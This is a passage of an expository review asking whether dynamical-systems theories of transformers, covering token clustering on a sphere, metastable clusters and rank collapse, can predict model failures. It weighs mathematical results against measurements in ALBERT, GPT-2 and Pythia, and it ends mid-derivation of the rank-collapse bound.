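# Can dynamical-systems theories of transformers predict where behavioural failures occur?

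## What these theories describe and what would count as a prediction

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns a text into lists of numbers, changes them step by step through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum or a planet in orbit. Around 2017, mathematicians began to treat the layers of deep networks as steps in time. They soon did the same with transformers, treating the words of the input as particles that act on one another.

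Part of the appeal of dynamical theory is that it can often predict failures before they happen. An engineer can use it to estimate how large waves must be to capsize a ship, without testing this on a real one. A comparable theory of language models would give the conditions for a failure before anyone had seen it. Researchers have proposed dynamical theories of representations that become indistinguishable, training runs that break down, errors on long inputs, repetitive text, answers that become bad or fabricated, and drift in long conversations.

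### How a transformer produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, the decoder-only transformer, as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Every layer adds an update to that vector, and the running total is called the token's residual stream. For example, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The one with 32 billion parameters has 64 layers, 5,120 numbers in each residual stream and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

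Tokens affect one another only through attention, which opens each layer. From the residual stream of token *i* the layer computes a query vector $q_i$. From every token *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key sets a weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the exponential gives high scores more than their proportional share of the weight. Token *i* then receives the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$, after one more matrix multiplication. The condition *m* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which prevents a token from using later text. A layer runs dozens of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its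 own matrices, and adds their results.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Modern models also normalise the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before each of these two blocks. Apart from some learned scaling, normalisation places every token on the surface of a sphere, so theorists often picture tokens as points moving on a sphere.

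After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, a sampler draws one token, and the program appends it to the text and starts again. Dividing the logits by a number called the sampling temperature before the softmax changes the odds. If the top two tokens' logits differ by 2, the top token is about 7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 and about 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding.

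### Layers, generated tokens and training steps

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, separates three iterations in a language model and gives each its own clock. Over layers, the state is the set of residual streams $x$, and layer $\ell$ applies the rule

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

where $f^{\ell}$ stands for that layer's attention and MLP. Over generated tokens, the state is the whole text so far, and each step adds one token drawn from the softmax. Over training, the state is the model's weights, and each step moves them slightly in a direction that lowers the prediction error on a batch of text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, draw the line between layers and text in other words. Their "vertical" trajectory follows one token up through the layers, and their "horizontal" trajectory follows the newest token's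 vector, at one fixed layer, as the text grows.

Layer steps are nested inside generation steps. A 64-layer model takes 500 generation steps to write a 500-token answer, and each step runs through all 64 layers. The weights stay fixed throughout. A result about one kind of iteration therefore does not carry over to another without further argument. For example, token vectors becoming more similar across layers does not imply that the generated text will repeat itself. Most behavioural failures show up in the generated text, where the theory is newest. In Farid's review of about 200 papers, most of the results on generation date from 2024 or later.

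### A ball in a landscape with two valleys

The field's vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example. A ball moves slowly, under heavy friction, over ground whose height at position *q* is $(q^2-1)^2/4$. The ground has valley floors at −1 and +1, separated by a hill at 0 that is a quarter of a unit high.

A fixed point is a place where the ball stays if nothing disturbs it. Both valley floors and the exact top of the hill are fixed points. Only the floors are attractors, meaning states that nearby states move toward, because the slightest push sends the ball away from the hilltop. The basin of attraction of the right-hand valley is every starting position to the right of the hilltop. Anyone who knows the basins can predict where the ball will settle from its starting position alone. Ideally, a theory of failure would let us predict from a prompt alone whether the model will fail.

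If the ground shakes, the ball moves around in one valley and eventually crosses the hill. According to a formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers published in 1940, the average wait before it crosses grows as $e^{\Delta U/D}$, where $\Delta U$ is the height of the hill and *D* is the strength of the shaking. With a hill of 0.25, cutting *D* from 0.05 to 0.025 makes the wait about 150 times longer. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that it isn't permanent but lasts so long that someone watching for a short time might think it was. In generated text, the sampling temperature corresponds to the shaking.

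A ball that moves in jumps can repeat a cycle here, unlike one that creeps downhill. Each jump equals the downhill slope times a step size, which is also how the simplest form of training changes a model's weights. Up to a step size of 1, the ball settles on a valley floor. At 1.05, in Farid's calculations, it overshoots and eventually alternates forever between two points on either side of the floor. This is a limit cycle, an attractor made of a repeating sequence of states. At 1.27 the cycle has four points, and near 1.6 the ball jumps erratically and crosses from valley to valley.

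Finally, when the landscape holds a great many balls that pull on one another, tracking each one becomes impractical, so theorists track only how densely the balls are spread across it. The mean-field limit is this description for infinitely many balls. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) applies it to attention by replacing the list of tokens with a probability distribution. This approximation looks reasonable for a document of 100,000 tokens but much less so for a ten-word prompt.

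### Three meanings of "collapse"

The literature uses "collapse" for three different events. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) describes one of them, rank collapse, in which token representations become more alike as they pass through layers of pure attention, until they all point in the same direction. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) treats rank collapse as an extreme form of "over-mixing".

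Engineers also speak of collapse when a training run fails. *MSign* (2026) uses "training collapse" for runs in which the loss, the measure of prediction error, falls smoothly and then suddenly spikes and diverges. In a one-billion-parameter model this happened around step 2,000. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged once its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) above its previous best for at least 600 consecutive steps. Shorter jumps, called loss spikes, do not always make a run fail. The training history that led to the largest *K2-Horizon* model contains 154 of them. In some theories, rank collapse causes training to fail, so the two events need separate names.

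"Model collapse" refers to the degradation of generative models trained on the output of earlier models. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. The feedback passes from one model to the next through the training data, so we can't infer anything from it about attention inside a single model.

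### Finite depth and changing weights

Many of the strongest theorems about attention concern infinite time. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proves that tokens tend to cluster as time goes to infinity if the weights stay constant. Real models have a finite number of layers, and their weights change from layer to layer. The *K2-Horizon* models have between 28 and 64 layers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 40 to 88 for six other open models, and GPT-3 has 96, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Larger models are not always deeper. The K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter flagship has 61 layers, three fewer than its 32-billion-parameter model.

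Each of those layers also has its own weights. In the picture of the valleys, the ground changes shape after every move, and the ball makes only about sixty moves. Where the ball would come to rest on unchanging ground is therefore weak evidence about where it will be after the last move. A theorem is more useful if it gives a rate, because the rate can be used to work out how much can happen in sixty steps. Results on metastable states can also help, because they describe what a system does long before it reaches its limit.

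Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, makes further simplifications, replacing the separate layers with a continuous flow and leaving out the MLPs, the multiple heads and the causal mask. Rigollet argues that the simplified model preserves the essential structure of attention and that attention with a causal mask behaves in closely related ways. That may well be right, but only measurements on trained models can establish it. Farid notes that whether a trained network approaches a smooth flow as its depth grows depends on its starting weights and on how each layer's update is scaled.

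Long-run concepts such as attractors and cycles apply better to generation, which can continue for many thousands of tokens with the same weights at every step. But the state is the entire text so far. It grows with each token, so the system never returns to an earlier state and, strictly speaking, never loops. If a sentence repeats forever, only the most recent stretch of text cycles. A claim that some output is an attractor therefore has to specify which part of the state it refers to.

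### Five questions for a claimed prediction

Dynamical vocabulary can describe almost any failure after it happens. We can say that a model repeating a sentence has fallen into an attractor, or that one drifting off the subject has left a basin, but these descriptions don't identify in advance which prompts will cause the failure. Farid guards against this by marking each link between a dynamical concept and a language model as proved, measured or conjectured. Two of the links that matter most for behaviour are marked as conjectures: that basins separate the prompts that lead to repetition from those that do not, and that a long coherent passage before drift is a metastable state. Five questions help to distinguish a prediction from a new name for a known failure.

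A prediction should come before the data, because a theorist who already knows the result can adjust an explanation to match it, often without noticing. A claim published with a test that could refute it deserves more weight than an explanation fitted afterwards, even if nobody has run the test yet.

A formula predicts an outcome only if its constants were fixed independently of that outcome. In the two-valley landscape, the shape of the ground determines the height of the hill, so Kramers' formula has no constants left to adjust. When Farid simulated 400 balls at each level of shaking, the escape times implied a hill height of 0.23, close to the true 0.25. Farid's formula for how long repetition loops survive in two small language models is a weaker case. It matched the data to within 0.02 units of temperature, but only with barriers of 7.0 and 9.0, whereas direct measurement gave typical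 values of 4.2 and 3.6. Farid attributes the mismatch to the many competing tokens that help to break a loop. Even so, the barriers were taken from the data the formula was meant to predict, so the match shows only that the formula can fit those data.

A theory has to predict failures better than a trivial baseline does. If a model fails on nine out of ten long inputs, for example, the rule "long inputs fail" is already right 90 per cent of the time on such inputs. The same standard applies to remedies. Farid built three controllers from the theory to keep GPT-2 out of loops, and none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

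A prediction should hold on other models and prompts, because chance alone can produce a striking match. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* shows four training runs that differ only in their random seed, two of which diverged. Its experiments therefore repeat each setting with 20 seeds. A result may also fail to hold for larger models. Farid repeated the loop measurements on models of 70 million to one billion parameters, and the *K2-Horizon* flagship is 375 times larger than the biggest of these.

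*Does it predict where a failure starts, or only describe one under way?* The K2 Team examined whether the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of text pushes on the weights, gives warning of loss spikes. In the last ten steps before a spike, a rise of one standard deviation in the norm nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Between 11 and 100 steps ahead, the norm carried no signal that the team could measure, and the team suspects that the late rise is part of the spike itself. Generated text poses the same problem. Farid lists as unsolved whether anyone can tell from the prompt and the weights, before the first token appears, that a loop will begin. This is the most important question for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, and a theory can describe a loop under way very accurately without predicting whether one will start.

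## The prediction that token representations cluster with depth

The most developed dynamical theory of transformers predicts that token vectors gather into clusters as they pass through the layers and, given enough layers, all end up pointing the same way. This could harm a model's answers, because once the differences between tokens disappear, attention can't pass them on. If the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" have merged by layer 40, every later layer gets the same information from both. Mathematicians have proved the prediction for a simplified transformer, but the evidence in trained models is mixed, and the simplest version fails for GPT-2.

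### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, reduce attention to its bare mechanism. Each of *n* tokens is a point $x_i$ on a sphere of radius one in *d* dimensions, and the layer number becomes a continuous time *t*. The query, key and value matrices all equal the identity, so a token attends most to the tokens that already resemble it. Token *i* then moves according to

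$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}}$$

Because every token has length one, $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between tokens *i* and *j*. The $A_{ij}$ are the softmax attention weights, so the sum is a weighted average of all the tokens. The operation $P_{x}y = y - \langle x,y\rangle x$ removes the part of that average that points along the token. The remainder moves the token along the sphere towards the tokens it attends to. One unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer, since each layer adds the average once.

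The inverse temperature β sets how selective attention is. At β = 0, every token receives the same weight. If one token has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with token *i* and another has 0.5, the closer one gets about 1.5 times the other's weight at β = 1 and about 37 times at β = 9. Real models have no single parameter β. The magnitude of the query and key matrices, together with the division by $\sqrt{d}$, has the same effect.

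The sphere is also a simplification, because the learned scaling in real normalisation turns it into an ellipsoid. Geshkovski and colleagues measured the scaling factors in ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model whose 24 layers share one set of weights. The factors had a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so the ellipsoid is very nearly a sphere.

The motion always increases one quantity, the interaction energy:

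$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\text{average}\big(e^{\beta c_{ij}}\big)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between tokens *i* and *j*, and the average runs over all $n^2$ pairs, including each token paired with itself. Closer pairs add more, so the energy is highest when all tokens sit at one point. An even spread over the sphere has the lowest energy of any distribution. The tokens move towards higher energy, unlike the ball in the two-valley landscape, which rolled downhill. The energy has no peaks other than those where all tokens coincide.

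Whether tokens cluster depends on the value matrix. If it equals minus the identity, tokens repel one another, the energy falls as they move, and they spread out. The clustering prediction therefore applies to attention whose value matrix makes tokens attract one another, and the architecture doesn't force training to produce such a matrix.

### The link to synchronising oscillators

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and a single angle $\theta_i$ describes each token. If we also divide by *n* instead of by the softmax's denominator, which makes the equation easier to analyse and changes its behaviour little, the angles obey

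$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\cos(\theta_j-\theta_i)}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

At β = 0 the exponential disappears, leaving a special case of a model that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto published in 1975 to explain how coupled oscillators synchronise. The standard demonstration uses metronomes on a board that can roll. Each metronome pushes the board, the board pushes the others, and after a while they tick together.

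Each oscillator in the full Kuramoto model has its own natural frequency, which the tokens lack, and the group synchronises only if the coupling is strong enough to overcome the spread of frequencies. Identical metronomes have no such spread, so they synchronise from almost every starting position. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and MLPs of a trained transformer may act like a spread of natural frequencies and so oppose clustering, but has not tested the idea.

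Raising β above zero makes nearby token representations attract each other more strongly than distant ones. Small clusters can then form before all the representations converge.

### When every token must end at one point

The central theorem is that, from almost every starting arrangement, all tokens converge to a single point as time goes to infinity. It holds for any number of tokens *n*, any β ≥ 0 and any dimension of at least three. Geshkovski and colleagues first proved it for β below a constant divided by *n* and for β above a constant times $n^2$. Results from the mathematics of synchronisation on spheres cover the values in between, and Rigollet reports that a later proof extends the theorem to the circle, the two-dimensional case.

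The argument has three steps. First, a motion that climbs a sufficiently smooth energy on a closed surface eventually settles at a stationary point, where the slope is zero. Second, every stationary point other than the single cluster has some direction in which the energy still rises. For example, two tight clusters at opposite poles have no sideways pull on them, but the slightest displacement can start them moving together. Third, the starting arrangements that lead exactly to these other stationary points have zero volume, so a random start has zero probability of being one of them.

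This proof does not establish how fast the tokens converge. A second theorem shows that if all tokens begin in one hemisphere, their distance to the final point shrinks exponentially. It holds for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. But the guaranteed rate is very low. At that rate, with 32 tokens and β = 1, it would take about 470 layers to shrink the remaining misalignment by a factor of 2.7.

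Random tokens always start in one hemisphere if there are no more tokens than dimensions. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, the probability is exactly one half, and it soon becomes negligible as the number of tokens grows further. The 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model has a width of 5,120 dimensions, so the probability for random tokens would be one half at 10,240 tokens. Real token vectors are not random, however, and in some trained models they start out closely aligned.

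The theorem leaves out the causal mask that most chatbots use. With identity weights, the first token can attend only to itself, so nothing pulls it sideways and it never moves. The second attends to itself and the first, so it moves towards the first. The third is pulled only towards those two, which are converging, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. Apart from exceptional starts, such as a token exactly opposite the first, every token ends up where the first one began. The tokens therefore still cluster under masking, but the first token alone determines where.

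#### Infinitely many tokens

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, study the mean-field limit, where there are infinitely many tokens and a smooth density replaces the list of them. They prove that the density contracts to a single point under two main conditions. The average of the starting vectors must not be zero, which rules out a perfectly even spread, and β must be below a threshold that depends on the starting density. After an initial period, the distance to the final point falls at least as fast as $e^{-t/100}$, which guarantees a reduction of only 47 per cent over 64 layers. The true rate may be much faster, but this bound is too weak to show that a real network is deep enough for its tokens to cluster.

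The theorem also holds when the query and key matrices change from layer to layer, as long as they stay small and change slowly. This brings it closer to real models, but it covers only weak attention, in which each token averages the others almost evenly.

The result needs some limit on β, because for β of 100 or more, Chen and colleagues construct an arrangement of infinitely many tokens that never becomes a single cluster. A finite number of tokens merges into one cluster from almost every starting arrangement at any β. Both results can hold because the infinite-token (mean-field) description approximates a finite number of tokens only for a limited time, and the usual bound on its error grows exponentially with *t*.

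High dimension weakens that bound further. For $n$ random tokens in $d$ dimensions, the starting error is proportional to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. With 100,000 tokens in 5,120 dimensions, this factor is 0.998, so even a long document barely reduces the error. Mathematicians have better bounds for some other measures of distance, but the bound for the standard measure gives little reason to trust the mean-field limit in a large language model.

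### How long clustering takes when all angles are equal

An exact calculation is possible in the special case where every pair of tokens starts with the same cosine similarity *g*. By symmetry, all pairs still share one cosine as it changes, so a single equation describes the whole system.

Take tokens *i* and *k*. Their cosine changes because both move, and by symmetry each contributes the same amount, so we can calculate one contribution and double it. Token *i* pays attention to three kinds of token:

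- Itself, which has no effect, because a token cannot slide towards where it already is.
- Token *k*, which changes the cosine by $1-g^2$ times its weight.
- The other *n* − 2 tokens, each of which changes it by $g-g^2$ times its weight.

Every token other than *i* has the same weight, $e^{\beta g}/(e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta g})$. Adding the contributions and doubling gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta g}(1-g)\big(1+(n-1)g\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta g}}$$

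If 32 tokens start at right angles, so that *g* = 0, the cosine initially rises at about 0.059 per unit of time at β = 1. At β = 9 it rises at about 0.00025, some 240 times more slowly, because each token attends almost entirely to itself. Each token gives itself 99.6 per cent of its attention weight, which does not move it, and the other 31 tokens share the remaining 0.4 per cent. At β = 1 each token gives itself only 8 per cent.

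Integrating the equation shows that the cosine reaches 0.9 after 2.9 units of time at β = 1, 4.6 at β = 4 and about 176 at β = 9. If a unit of time is one layer, the tokens in a 64-layer model would cluster within the first five layers at β = 1 and β = 4. At β = 9 they would leave the last layer with a common cosine of about 0.02, almost as different as when they entered, even though the same theorem about infinite time covers all three cases.

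Once the tokens are close, the attention weights are nearly equal, and the gap 1 − *g* shrinks as $e^{-2t}$ whatever β is. A high β delays the start of clustering but doesn't slow its final stage.

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this special case should describe random inputs well. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that it does, with a probability of at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$, if the dimension *d* is large enough. For *n* = 32 tokens, this bound is above zero only when *d* exceeds about $10^{212}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any network that could be built. However, they also simulated 32 tokens from 1,024 random starts and checked the formula against the times at which pairs reached a cosine of 0.999. The agreement improved as the dimension rose, and Rigollet shows it becoming close between 128 and 1,024 dimensions, which is well within the range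 of real models.

### Clusters that outlast the network

A language model would fail if all its token representations merged into a single cluster, yet language models work. The theory explains this by metastability. At large β, the tokens first form several clusters, which persist so long that the network reaches its last layer before they merge.

In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw tokens settle into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9, and the clusters then held for a while. They had no proof of this effect in 2023 and stated it as an open problem. Geshkovski, Koubbi, Polyanskiy and Rigollet solved it the following year for tokens that start in well-separated groups. According to Rigollet's account of the proof, each group contracts to a tight cluster within a time proportional to β. The clusters then stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with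 β.

This happens because, when β is large, a token responds mainly to tokens within an angle of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ radians, which is 19 degrees at β = 9 and 6 degrees at β = 100. Clusters much farther apart than this barely affect one another. The energy landscape around such an arrangement is almost flat, so the tokens move very slowly.

Eventually the closest pair of clusters merges, then the next closest, and the energy stays nearly flat for long periods between sudden rises. In the limit of large β, the time to the first merger scales as $e^{\beta(1-c)}$, where *c* is the cosine between the two closest clusters. At β = 9 this factor is about 90 for clusters 60 degrees apart and about 8,100 for clusters at right angles. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that a 64-layer network with selective attention would reach its last layer with several clusters still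 unmerged.

Linearising the motion around an even spread of tokens also gives an estimate of the number of clusters, which grows as $\sqrt{\beta}$. The counts of two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9 happen to equal $\sqrt{\beta}$ exactly, but each comes from a single simulation, and the theory does not specify the constant of proportionality.

Metastability makes the theory more realistic and harder to refute. The original prediction was that tokens become increasingly alike with depth. The amended version allows one cluster, several clusters or almost no clustering, depending on β and the number of layers. A firm prediction would require someone to measure an effective β in a trained model and calculate the number of clusters from it before looking at the tokens.

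### What learned weights, MLPs and normalisation change

In *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025) allow the query, key and value matrices to differ from the identity, as they do in real transformers, but every layer must still use the same three matrices. They let β grow with the number of tokens, as some recent models do for long inputs, and find that the tokens move in phases of very different durations.

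The first phase, alignment, lasts for a time that does not depend on β. During this phase, attention is so selective that each token responds only to the point on the sphere that best matches its query. The tokens hardly interact, and each one moves as if it were repeatedly multiplied by the matrix $VK^{\top}Q$, where *Q*, *K* and *V* are the query, key and value matrices. This turns the tokens towards the matrix's dominant directions, so they flatten onto a lower-dimensional subspace. The result holds for any invertible matrices if the starting density is smooth and nowhere zero.

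The heat phase takes a time proportional to β, and Bruno and colleagues can describe it only for some kinds of matrix. Within the subspace, the density of tokens obeys the heat equation, which smooths the tokens out when it runs forwards and sharpens small bumps into clusters when it runs backwards. The signs of the learned weights determine the direction. When clusters form, they merge pair by pair over exponentially long times, as in the identity case.

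Some weights produce no clusters. For example, if the value matrix is a rotation and the queries and keys match directly, tokens can circle the sphere forever. In a real model, a rise in alignment over the layers does not prove that tokens attract one another, because a shared matrix can turn them all toward the same direction without any interaction between them. One could test for this by running a token through the layers without the others and checking whether it still ends up in the same direction.

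Leaving out MLPs is a larger gap. An MLP processes each token independently, so it can push apart two tokens that are close but not two that are identical. Bruno and colleagues expect it to act as a drift whose effect depends on its size relative to attention, and they leave the analysis to later work. Geshkovski and colleagues also omit MLPs, while noting that they are critical in applications. The argument for clustering assumes that only attention moves the tokens, so the theorems do not apply to a network in which MLPs make half the updates.

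The placement of normalisation has a clearer effect. The basic model rescales each token after attention has updated it. GPT-2 and the Llama models rescale a copy of the token before attention and leave the residual stream free to grow. As the norm of a token's residual vector grows, each layer's update changes its direction less. Rigollet shows that, in the equal-angle case, this arrangement slows the final approach to a single cluster from $e^{-2t}$ to about $1/t^2$. The tokens still cluster eventually, but a model of ordinary depth can apply more layers before they do.

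The method of encoding word order also affects how tokens move. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods in a model without normalisation, where tokens can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Adding a position vector to each token changes little, because it only shifts the point tokens move towards. Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, makes shrinkage less likely. In a trained model with its normalisation and MLPs removed, token lengths and the distances between tokens grew faster with rotary encoding.

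### What trained models show

The most favourable evidence comes from ALBERT. Geshkovski and colleagues fed it one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph and plotted the cosines between all pairs of tokens at successive layers. The share of pairs with a cosine near 1 grew through to the last layer. Because ALBERT's layers share their weights, the same layer can be applied repeatedly beyond the trained depth. Applying it up to 48 times, twice that depth, strengthened the clustering further.

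ALBERT is also the model most likely to behave as the theory predicts, because its weights are the same in every layer, as the theorems assume, and it has no causal mask. The result shows that clustering can still occur in a model with learned matrices, several attention heads and MLPs. It is little evidence about models whose weights change from layer to layer, and because it comes from a single paragraph of text, it cannot show how much the effect varies between texts.

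Farid made the corresponding measurement in GPT-2, which has twelve layers with different weights, a causal mask and normalisation before attention. Farid rescaled every token's vector to length one, averaged the vectors and took the length of the average. This length is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they point in all directions. Farid averaged it over 20 prompts, once with random weights and once with the trained weights.

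With random weights, the alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the depth of the network. The theory, published about three years earlier, correctly predicted the direction of this change but not its size. In trained GPT-2, tokens entered the first layer with an alignment of 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 throughout. Because the alignment was already high before any attention had acted, it came from the learned token vectors rather than from clustering over the layers. A trivial forecast that alignment stays at its starting value describes trained GPT-2 better than the prediction that it rises towards 1.

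People use trained models, so the second result is the one that matters for behaviour. The first matters mainly at the start of training, when rank collapse can slow learning.

However, the measurement does not rule out metastable clusters. Two tight, equally large clusters 72 degrees apart would have an alignment of 0.81, and so would a single loose cloud of suitable width. An average cannot distinguish the two, or show whether a cloud broke up into clusters as it passed through the layers. Plotting all pairwise cosines for GPT-2, as Geshkovski and colleagues did for ALBERT, would settle the matter.

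Some evidence suggests that such groups exist. Pham and colleagues trained a 24-layer model on Wikipedia text under constraints that make tokens move apart, then projected the tokens' paths through the layers onto two dimensions. In the later layers, the tokens formed groups that moved in similar directions, even with normalisation and MLPs. They saw similar groups in GPT-2 without any constraints. These results fit several clusters better than a single one. But groups that look distinct in two dimensions may overlap or split in the full space, and comparing the number of clusters with the number the theory predicts would be a much stronger test.

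#### Layers that stretch differences

If attention only pulled tokens together, small differences between them should shrink from layer to layer. Farid measured how strongly each layer amplifies a tiny change to the residual streams in two small Pythia models. After correcting for the general growth of the vectors, a change in the most amplified direction grew by a factor of about 2 per layer before training and about 10 after it in the 70-million-parameter model. In the 160-million-parameter model, the factor rose from about 1.8 to about 9.

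Trained layers therefore amplify some differences strongly, but they don't keep amplifying the same ones. In the smaller model, the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching was 67 per cent of the sum of the single layers' logarithms at the start of training and 36 per cent at the end. If every layer stretched the same direction as the layer before it, the figure would be 100 per cent. Training seems to make each layer stretch a different direction, which is hard to reconcile with one force drawing all tokens to a common point.

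These numbers come from eight prompts of 16 tokens and describe only the most stretched direction. A change in that direction may move many tokens together instead of separating them, and differences in most other directions could still shrink. Farid's review also lists work by Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), who measured the layer Jacobians of trained models and used them to describe each layer as approximately linear around a given input. These matrices describe how a layer responds to small changes, so using them to track the differences between pairs of tokens could test more directly whether representations cluster.

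#### A reported oscillation

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports that the internal states of language models zigzag instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors. Anderson recorded more than 25,000 chains of reasoning from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on problems in law, science, code and mathematics. In every subject and at both sizes, each change in state tended to partly reverse the previous one, with an average cosine of about −0.4 between them.

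The figure tracks only last-layer states, from one generated token to the next. It can't show whether tokens cluster across layers, so it isn't evidence against clustering with depth, although it may look like it.

The value of −0.4 is also close to what unrelated states would produce. If successive states were independent draws from the same distribution, each pair of consecutive steps would share a draw, which enters one step with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. In high dimensions, this alone produces an average cosine of −0.5, so most of the apparent oscillation may only reflect differences between consecutive words. Anderson suggests that attention and MLPs pull in opposite directions, but a recording of the last layer alone cannot separate their contributions.

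### Whether clustering leads to visible errors

Geshkovski and colleagues link clustering to output by interpreting the final arrangement of tokens as the probability distribution of the next word. Under this interpretation, a few clusters would mean a few likely continuations, and a single cluster would mean no variety. This doesn't fit the decoder-only models behind today's chatbots, which calculate the next word's probabilities from the last token's vector alone. That vector can encode a wide choice of words even if every other token's vector points the same way.

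Clustering could more plausibly cause failures through lost information, as in the example of "Paris" and "Rome". Pham and colleagues provide evidence on a related question. For layers without normalisation or MLPs, they worked out which attention weights make tokens shrink towards zero and which make them grow. They then trained complete models with attention weights constrained to one regime or the other, or to a mix with equal numbers of shrinking and growing directions. They tested language models on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and on Wikipedia text read character by character (EnWik8), and an image classifier on ImageNet. The table gives averages over five runs. Perplexity and bits per character both measure prediction error, so lower is better.

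| Constraint on attention | WikiText-103 perplexity | EnWik8 bits per character | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.63 | 1.331 | 71.80% |
| Tokens shrink | 32.24 | 1.350 | 71.34% |
| Mixed | 31.91 | 1.345 | 71.60% |
| Tokens grow | 31.12 | 1.324 | 71.96% |

On all three tasks, the growing model does best and the shrinking model does worst. The comparison between those two is the fairest, because both have constrained weights. On WikiText-103, the shrinking model's perplexity is 3.6 per cent higher than the growing model's. A change to rotary encoding that discourages shrinkage also lowered perplexity, from 31.37 to 31.06.

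In this experiment "convergence" means that tokens shrink to zero length, whereas in the particle model they keep their length and come to share a direction. The result therefore does not prove that clustering in the particle model's sense harms a model. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the models in the growing regime made the best predictions, and their tokens gathered into a few groups with common directions. Some clustering may be useful, for instance if it brings together words that play the same part in a sentence. Rigollet likewise regards several clusters as desirable and only the collapse to one as a loss.

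The differences are also averages over whole datasets. A perplexity that is 3.6 per cent higher doesn't show which prompts the model will fail on or what kind of mistakes it will make. A direct test would use one trained model, measure how far the token vectors merge on each of several thousand questions, and check whether the model is wrong more often when they merge more, comparing questions of the same length and difficulty. To forecast those errors, the theory would also have to predict the amount of merging from the weights and the prompt before anyone ran the model.

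## Rank collapse and failed training runs

Token vectors steadily merge across the layers of a GPT-2 with random weights, but not in trained GPT-2. Training has to start from random weights, and if the vectors have already merged at that point, attention may be unable to learn. Theories of this problem give conditions that an engineer can check before the first training step, and one of them predicts the loss at the end of training. These theories come closest in the field to calculating in advance the limit beyond which a system fails.

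### How pure attention loses rank

*Attention is Not All You Need* studies a transformer without MLPs or skip connections. A skip connection adds a layer's output to the token's old vector. Without skip connections, there is no residual stream, and each layer replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors.

To see why this destroys the differences between tokens so quickly, split each vector into a part that all tokens share and a deviation of its own, and let *r* be the overall size of the deviations. The attention score between tokens *i* and *j* then has four parts:

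- Two parts are the same for every *j*. The softmax ignores them, because adding a constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change its weights.
- One part depends only on *j*, so it gives every token the same weights.
- The last part multiplies the deviation of *i* by the deviation of *j*, so its size is proportional to $r^2$.

Only the last part makes tokens attend differently, so their weights differ by about $r^2$. These weights then average deviations of size *r*, which leaves differences of about $r^3$:

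$$r_{\ell+1} \le c\, r_\ell^{\,3}$$

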